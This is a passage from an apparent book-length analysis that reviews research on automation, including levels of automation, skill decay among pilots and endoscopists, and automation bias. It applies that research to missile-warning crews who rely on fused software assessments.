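Endsley and Kiris built on older experiments that compared people who steered a system with people who watched an autopilot steer it. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens gave eighteen male students a small screen on which a cursor had to follow a moving target. Some students controlled the cursor with a stick, while others watched an autopilot do so. Several times in each trial, the computer switched the control signal from mostly setting the cursor's speed to mostly setting its acceleration, which made the cursor much harder to keep on target. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change.

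Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed into one score:

score = 10 × A − T

Here T is the average response time in seconds, and A is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. A is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. A student who guessed and took five seconds would score 0, and one who was always right instantly would score 10.

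The students who steered were much faster and more accurate at detecting failures than those who watched. Kessel and Wickens also had some students switch roles. One group steered for three days and then monitored for three, a second did the reverse, and a third monitored for all six days. The students who had steered first became better monitors than students who were new to the task. The third group did not benefit comparably from its first three days of monitoring. Students who monitored before steering had only a small advantage over beginners on the first day of testing, and it was gone by the second. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, concluded that monitors who have controlled a system by hand use different perceptual cues from monitors who have not.

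Gawron reports that in another of Kessel and Wickens's experiments, detection did not get worse when they removed the stick's resistance, which should have made the change harder to feel. This result counts against their explanation that the students who steered did better partly because they could feel the change through their hands.

The advantage of steering also disappears in some tasks. Ephrath and Curry had fifteen professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility, sometimes in gusty wind. Each pilot controlled both the sideways and the vertical flight path, one of them, or neither. The pilots were slower to detect failures in a part they were flying by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. Rouse, quoted by Gawron, tried to reconcile the results by suggesting that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them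 enough attention to use those cues. Following a target on a screen may meet both conditions, but landing blind in a gusty tailwind probably leaves too little attention.

A warning officer does not steer missiles, so the officer gets no cues from steering and loses no attention to it. The basic comparison between controllers and monitors therefore says little about a warning watch. The effect of swapping roles is more relevant. When the former controllers became monitors they no longer had a working stick, yet they still did better, so they must have learned something about the system's behaviour that they could recognise by eye. An officer who has matched satellite and radar reports by hand might have a similar advantage in spotting a bad match by software. (Whether that advantage would survive years without practice is a separate matter.)

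Failures were also much more common in the experiment than at NORAD. The students faced about five in each two-and-a-half-minute trial and knew that more were coming, while NORAD had perhaps two or three computer errors a year.

### Which part of the job the machine does

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by whether the person, the computer or both did each part.

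Thirty students tried these levels on a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for letting them through, and there were always too many to eliminate. Kaber and Endsley report that each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times at unpredictable moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was present, what it meant and what would happen next.

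The students recovered most slowly when they had been queuing up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students had been concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the current state of the system. But the students understood the situation better when the computer helped with the selection or did it for them, even at full automation. This is the opposite of what happened in the navigation experiment. The likely reason is that the students were short of time, so handing over part of the work left them more time to look at the screen.

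At one of the ten levels, the student and the computer generated options together, and the computer then selected and carried out a queue of them. This level produced good understanding but slow recovery. A person can therefore understand the situation well and still be slow to take over. A commander who tests a crew's awareness by asking what the display means could overestimate the crew's readiness to take over.

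The targeting experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) used the task closest to a warning officer's. The computer located and identified a target, and a pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The result supports leaving the person a real decision, but it concerns response speed, not whether pilots noticed that the computer had identified the wrong target.

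Experiments like these are small and partly contradict each other, so Wickens and several co-workers pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. It tested what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later summarised and defended the meta-analysis.

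Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two orders agreed using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, this is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. If performance after a failure is worse at every step up in automation, τ is −1. If automation makes no consistent difference, τ is around 0.

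| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the losses are less consistent than the gains. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The analysts counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so the awareness row covers more than answers to questions about the situation. Because τ uses only rankings, it does not show whether people took one second or one minute longer to recover.

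The analysts divided the path from information to action into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Six experiments let them compare automation that stopped at analysis with automation that also helped to select the action. In these experiments, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The analysts' explanation was that people remember a situation better if they have had to choose what to do about it.

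That number should be read with some caution, because only two of the six experiments seem to have contributed a result for performance after a breakdown, and both came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The meta-analysis did not find a safe medium degree of automation. Each increase seemed to add some risk, with a larger jump when the machine began to choose. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, one of the two experiments, had described the view, common at the time, that a medium degree would give people most of the benefit and keep them in the loop.

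### The argument over nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that the results applied to professionals in complex workplaces. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, listed control-room studies going back to 1997. They have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot predict performance in a power station by scaling up results from boxes on a screen.

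Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence is an experiment reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, and their performance after a failure did not get measurably worse. Workload also did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

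Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The most serious of their five objections is that the simulated failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computerised procedures helping the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. A better aid might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

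They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also had not measured routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off, and the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

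Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, answered each point and kept their conclusion. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, later argued that definitions of failure can be too narrow or too broad, and used three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow ones. Fifteen commentaries on that paper followed, and the two sides have not settled the dispute.

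Two missile-warning incidents give some support to Skraaning and Jamieson on how to define "automation failure." If the term covers only equipment breakdowns, it excludes the test data of 1979 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, even though both left people with a dangerous false impression.

Wickens and colleagues have the better argument about the experiment itself. A stuck valve that the crew must handle with working equipment is like a real missile launch that the warning system reports correctly. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect automation to help officers in a real attack, or at least not hinder them. It provides little evidence about false warnings, where the officer must discover that the automated aid is wrong. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mostly from novices. One of the few pooled experiments with professionals,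 on air traffic control, showed no relationship between automation and any of the six variables analyzed. Nobody has shown how large the effect is among experienced warning crews.

### When there is nothing to steer

Experiments on diagnosis are a better guide to missile-warning work than experiments on steering. Kerstholt and Passenier, whose work Gawron describes, asked thirty maritime students to deal with faults in a simulated ship's systems. Some had a fully automated aid that diagnosed the fault. Others had an interactive aid that gave the same advice but required them to enter values from the affected systems. The students with the fully automated aid took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the aids, the students who had entered values approached faults in a more structured way.

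The two groups got the same advice, so the difference probably came from what they had to do to get it. This fits the explanation from the navigation experiment, and here feedback felt through a stick can't account for the difference. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make a similar argument about current AI tools in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They think designers often automate a person's analysis when they mean to support it, which leaves the person as a passive supervisor. Their argument is about design, and the ship experiment is stronger evidence.

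A fused assessment falls under information analysis, on the safer side of the boundary in the meta-analysis. This offers limited reassurance for missile warning because, while a pilot analyses the situation and then decides what to do, a warning officer's main decision is itself an assessment of whether an attack is real. When software reports "attack in progress, high confidence", it has already made most of that assessment, and the officer can only agree or object. Under SAC's alert instructions in June 1980, there was not even a gap between assessment and action.

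The delays in many of these experiments would matter little in a warning post. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, students at every level recovered control within about half a minute on average. A few more seconds would hardly have changed the outcome in November 1979, when the crews needed minutes to reach a conclusive judgment. The Cali pilots' slow attempt to understand what had gone wrong is the more worrying comparison, because a warning crew that spent several minutes puzzling over an assessment might use up most of the time before a submarine-launched missile arrived.

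The American crews of 1980 were also more active than the participants in most monitoring experiments. Their frequent conferences about harmless detections gave them a reason to think about the data even when nothing threatened North America. Software that resolved such cases before anyone saw them would save the crews much work, but it would also remove the activity most likely to keep them following the situation between real warnings.

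## Losing the skill to read the data

An officer who loses track of events on one shift can start fresh on the next, but a lost skill takes longer to regain. A refresher course may be enough for an experienced officer whose skill has decayed, but not for a newcomer who never learned it.

Medical educators have the same worry about AI. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the terms "deskilling" and "never-skilling", and add "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that passes for a real one. An officer might pick up such a skill by learning what a launch looks like from software that sometimes labels reflected sunlight as a launch.

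### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and took a test some time later. They expressed the change in each study as

d = (M₂ − M₁) / S

where M₁ is the average score straight after training, M₂ is the average score on the later test, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A d of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation. After discarding 11 outliers, they had 178 results from 8,719 people, with an average d of −0.95.

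| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

A drop of about 1.3 standard deviations is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after a year without practice would do worse than about 90% of freshly trained people. (The paper's abstract puts the loss after a year slightly higher, at 1.4.)

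The table is not a forgetting curve, though. People seem to lose more in a week than in two months, which makes no sense for a single skill, so researchers probably used different tasks at different intervals. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, only three come from gaps of more than a year, and 88% come from laboratories. They therefore provide little support for any claim about an officer who has not read sensor data for three years.

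Cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem solving and decisions, declined more than physical tasks, with an average d of −1.15 against −0.75. Accuracy scores fell about three times as much as speed scores, although the speed figure came from only 637 people. Reading sensor data for missile warning is mostly cognitive and accuracy matters a great deal, so it belongs with the skills that fade more.

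Later reviews agree that unused skills fade but disagree on how much. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covered 457 reports on skills with a physical component. It estimated that people who stop practising lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed they gained after about thirteen. A meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice.

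Watching a machine do a task also differs from not doing it at all. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people practised during the gap, even mentally. A warning officer who reads fused assessments all day is still thinking about missiles, and some of that thinking may count as practice. To find out, researchers need to study people who have supervised automation for years, and airlines employ thousands of them.

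### Pilots flying on raw data

An airline pilot usually follows a flight director, a computed display cue that shows where to steer, or lets the autopilot steer. Flying on "raw data" means switching both off and using the basic instruments, such as the altimeter and airspeed indicator. These readings are closer to a warning officer's single-sensor reports than to radar returns. But the pilot has to combine them to understand what the aircraft is doing, and the automation normally does much of that work.

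In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and two co-workers trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering the steps of a procedure and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in working pilots. They put sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, into a full simulator for about five hours. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions. All sixteen had trained on raw data early in their careers, but only two said they ever practised with all the automation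 off.

Their hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, pilots flying on raw data missed 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they kept to their speeds better on raw data, missing 2 of 32, compared with 12 of 32 when they steered by hand with the flight director's help.

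The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that tracks the route and asked them to navigate with radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the sixteen tuned the first beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

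The third test is the most relevant to false warnings. Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and then made three instruments give wrong readings.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Looked at other instruments | Went off target | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
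| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five of the sixteen showed no sign of looking at the working altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the eleven who did check it also strayed. During the airspeed fault, pilots had no correct airspeed reading available, and half of them set off the stall warning at least four times before they sorted out the problem.

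Officers at Strategic Air Command made the same kind of check in June 1980 when they compared two screens. This takes little skill in reading returns, but the altimeter result suggests that crews may still lose the ability after years of automation, because the habit of looking for a second source and acting on it may need practice. Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that this training covered only a few familiar failures.

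Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, with no scores from before they moved to automated aircraft and no comparison group that had stayed on older ones, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation does, and lose them by daydreaming while it works. A simpler explanation is that the pilots made mistakes because they were daydreaming during the test. The experiment cannot fully separate this loss of awareness from a loss of skill.

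Other researchers are less confident that hand-flying skills survive. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach on raw data, in four equal groups of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

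The four groups matter because an earlier experiment had compared only the two extremes. In 2014, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. Seven captains and two first officers flew outside the limits for a pilot's licence. The captains had averaged about three landings in the previous month and the first officers about seventeen. But the captains were also twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice was only one possible explanation. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested captains and first officers from both fleets, so they could compare pilots of the same rank.

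These results conflict with Casner's less than they appear to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas the other two experiments recorded small deviations from the ideal path. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues warned that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for this kind of test. Hand-flying skills probably do decline without recent practice, but less than skills in navigation and diagnosis.

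The finding about recent practice is more troubling for warning officers. The long-haul captains had about 15,000 flying hours each, more than four times as many as the first officers, but flew less accurately. Years of service may likewise be a poor measure of a warning officer's current ability to read sensor data.

### Doctors looking for polyps

Colonoscopy is a closer match for a warning officer's work than flying, which involves a lot of steering. The doctor has to decide whether something in an image is real. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and watches the video for polyps, particularly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems now draw a box on the live video around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

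Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says they compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before each centre introduced AI and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

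It is less clear whether the doctors had lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal times, which measure how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out. The doctors may have just started to hurry, a change in effort that they could reverse the next day. The study also included only nineteen doctors.

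Critics also pointed out that the secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than the others, because advanced growths are less common than adenomas in general and a study of this size could easily miss a fall in their detection. The differences between the patients and the missing withdrawal times are more serious, because either could explain the whole drop.

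A later trial in Norway did not find the same result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial used a slightly different measure, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

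| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement in the table, but three of the doctors with lower detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the improvement almost disappeared. They did not adjust in that comparison for differences between the patients, who were more likely to have symptoms in the last phase.

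The Norwegian study is better evidence than the Polish one in one respect, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance, but it doesn't rule out some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, which unlike the Norwegian one was adjusted for other factors, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest decline. Norway's experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. They used it for only about five months on average, a short time compared with an officer's career.

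The colonoscopy studies are also a limited guide to missile warning because the doctors still see the raw video. The AI only adds a box to it, so even doctors who rely heavily on the box look at bowel tissue all day. An officer who receives only a fused assessment never sees the sensor data behind it, and so gets less practice than any doctor in these studies. If there was no deskilling in Norway, that is good news for displays that put the machine's judgment on top of the sensor data, but we can learn much less from it about displays that replace the data.

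### Skills that never form

All of Casner's pilots had learned to fly on raw data before automation took over most of the work. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings depend on this early training and might not hold if it were cut back. Mitchell and colleagues fear that people who learn a job with AI agents may never build the foundations they would need to take over from one. This fear is reasonable, but there is much less evidence for it than for skill decay, and some of that evidence suggests the opposite.

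The most direct test again comes from colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Training took at least 500 supervised procedures, and the comparison covered each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the other three, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI had stopped the skill from forming.

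Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer looking, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the examinations. The explanation is plausible because a box on the screen prompts a trainee to look again at a particular spot, much as a supervisor's comment would.

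But there were only six doctors, so even with 6,000 patients the result is very weak evidence about trainees in general. In Norway, the six experienced doctors' individual detection rates ranged from 12% to 37% before any of them had used the AI in the trial. With differences that large between doctors, a gap of five points between two groups of three could easily come from who happened to be in each group.

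Most controlled experiments on learning with AI have been short. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite one by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which people learned to use a programming library. AI assistance could affect what they learned, and the outcome depended on how they interacted with it. Gan and Gan treat this as evidence about forming a skill, and note that it does not measure how an existing skill deteriorates over the long term. Learning a library is also quite different from learning to recognise a rocket motor in infrared data. The experiment is still evidence against assuming that every kind of assistance affects learners in the same way.

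Tsim and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Teng and colleagues, that bears on mis-skilling. Medical students who saw misleading explanations from an AI made less accurate diagnoses than those who saw none, and their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right. If something similar happened on a watch, an officer who had learned from faulty software might be as confident in wrong judgments as in right ones, so colleagues could not use that confidence as a guide.

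Calculators give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They say AI might be different, though, because a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas newer systems can also take over the reasoning. Software that computes an impact point is like a calculator, but software that reports "attack in progress, high confidence" does the reasoning an officer would have learned the most from.

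### Why a crew can still look competent

None of the studies described here tested missile-warning crews. Research on other work gives fairly strong grounds to expect that officers who stop reading sensor data will get worse at it, with diagnosis more at risk than routine procedure. Any estimate of how much worse, or how soon, would be a guess. Newcomers who start with fused assessments can also be expected to read sensor data poorly, mainly because people do not acquire a skill they never practise. The studies of trainees do not contradict this, since those trainees were practising with help.

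A commander may not foresee either problem, and asking the officers would not settle the question. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the standard for a US airline transport licence on all five. The data came from their first attempts, which they made without a briefing. That is a sensible way to test an emergency skill, because crews get no briefing before a false warning.

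Good day-to-day results can also hide a loss of skill. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for while an automated checker catches most errors. A better checker makes each hour of practice less valuable on ordinary days, so the organisation pays for less. In their example, staff with the weakest checker catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75% when it first fails, whereas staff with the best checker catch 99.3% and 21.5%.

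Gan and Gan chose their assumptions for illustration, so these figures are not estimates for any real workplace. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, partly because it does not depend on complacency. The organisation in the model knows that skills fade but cuts practice anyway because this saves money on most days. Gan and Gan also assume, optimistically, that people know the checker has failed and can start rebuilding their skills straight away. A warning crew that receives a false assessment may not know that anything has failed, and has only minutes to respond.

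Staff turnover can hide the loss for longer still, as Bainbridge feared it would in automated plants. Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen on a watch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that officers serve for four years, that a quarter of them leave each year, and that four officers stand each watch. When software replaces the sensor displays, everyone at the post has experience of reading them. If p is the share of officers who still have that experience, and rosters are random, the chance that a watch includes at least one of them is roughly

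1 − (1 − p)⁴

| Years after the change | Officers who have read sensor data | Watches with at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 94% |
| 3 | 25% | 68% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Half of the experience has gone after two years, and all of it after four. At two years, 94% of watches still have someone experienced to ask, so an exercise that scores the crew as a whole might show almost no change, particularly if the others have learned to turn to that person when something looks odd.

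The arithmetic also overestimates the veterans' ability, because it assumes that an officer who last read sensor data three years ago can still do it. The retention research suggests that many could not, at least without a refresher. By the third year, the person everyone on a watch regards as the expert could have had no more recent practice than the newest arrival.

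## Having the data and checking it

A warning officer can have a working sensor display, know how to read it, and still act on the computer's assessment without looking at the display. Psychologists study this by giving people an automated aid and the evidence needed to check it, then making the aid give wrong answers. In the most useful experiments, a computer also logged every reading that participants looked at, so researchers could distinguish people who never checked from people who checked and still got the answer wrong.

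### Following advice and trusting silence

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, without adequately checking other evidence. An officer who reports an attack because the software signalled one, without looking at the satellite display, makes what psychologists call a commission error. An officer who overlooks real launches on that display because the software has raised no alarm makes an omission error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term "automation bias" even to people who favour a system's output despite contradictory information.

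Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a basic simulator. Half had an automated aid, and the other half had only the flight instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those without it. An imperfect aid can therefore leave people worse off than no aid.

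These problems affect professionals too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. A second officer on the watch is therefore only a partial safeguard. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they would for a crew in the first minutes of an alert.

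Following the software is often sensible, though. Suppose it classifies 99 of 100 detections correctly, and an officer working from the sensor data gets 90 right. If the officer overrules the software every time they disagree, the post will be right 90 times instead of 99. Deferring to the software is a mistake when the other evidence is clear and the officer doesn't use it. This is also a different problem from lost skill. As Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who defers to an aid may be competent, so an organisation has to test for the two separately.

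### Status or recommendation

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with software that describes the situation or advises on what to do about it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes an American system called Missile Minder that gathered information for commanders and recommended which units to use against which threats. Operators could also let the system generate the commands automatically.

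In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air-defence task. Some received status information about the aircraft, some a recommendation, and some both. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered less among participants who had seen only the status information.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the idea on pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but they call for opposite responses. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if the ice is on the wing, but pull back and raise the flaps if it is on the tailplane. Acting on the wrong diagnosis makes the stall worse, and the pilot usually cannot see the tail to check.

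Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing condition, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* attributes the harm mainly to pilots following the aid even though it contradicted what they could feel of the aircraft's behavior.

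In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also varied the aid's reliability, setting it at either 80% or 60%. Eighteen participants matched friendly artillery units to enemy targets under time pressure. One kind of aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended decisions to different degrees.

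Participants decided faster with correct advice than by hand. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when the aid recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. At 60%, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong. So the aid that only organised information had an advantage when the automation was fairly reliable, which is presumably when people are most inclined to rely on it.

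The value of a recommendation depends on how often the aid is right. The average accuracy of a person using it is

average accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × B

where r is the aid's reliability, A is the person's accuracy when the aid is right, and B is the person's accuracy when it is wrong. With some made-up figures, suppose people given recommendations score 98% when the aid is right and 50% when it is wrong, whereas people given status information score 95% and 80%. The recommendation then produces the better average once the aid is right more than about 91% of the time.

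Designers of ordinary software could reasonably choose the recommendation above that point. For a false attack warning, however, the average is the wrong thing to maximise. B needs to be high because accepting one wrong assessment could start a war, even if thousands of others were correct.

An important limitation of these three experiments as evidence about sensor data is that none compared raw data with a fused assessment. A status display that reads "tailplane icing" already gives a conclusion, so it is more like "attack in progress" than a stream of infrared intensities. Sarter and Schroeder compared a conclusion with a conclusion plus advice. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman did, however, recommend tools for inspecting raw data where designers cannot guarantee reliable decisions.

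### Counting the checks

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin came closer to a direct test by recording what people looked at. Their participants, all engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range by itself. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis.

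A student could accept the diagnosis immediately or first check tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent conditions. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings the student had opened. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) call the readings "raw data", though they are closer to a warning officer's single-sensor reports.

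The students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid. The experimenters had also told them that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 students used a diagnostic aid to deal with 14 faults over 100 minutes. On average they looked at 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. For the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. These students had already been checking less while the aid was working well. During the first nine faults they looked at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error.

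*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* contains two further experiments. In the first, 56 students worked in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three had an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong. The students with an aid opened 93.5% of the minimum readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. This is a higher percentage than for Bahner's students, but the two are not directly comparable because Bahner and colleagues counted every relevant reading. Despite this checking, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group working by hand, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

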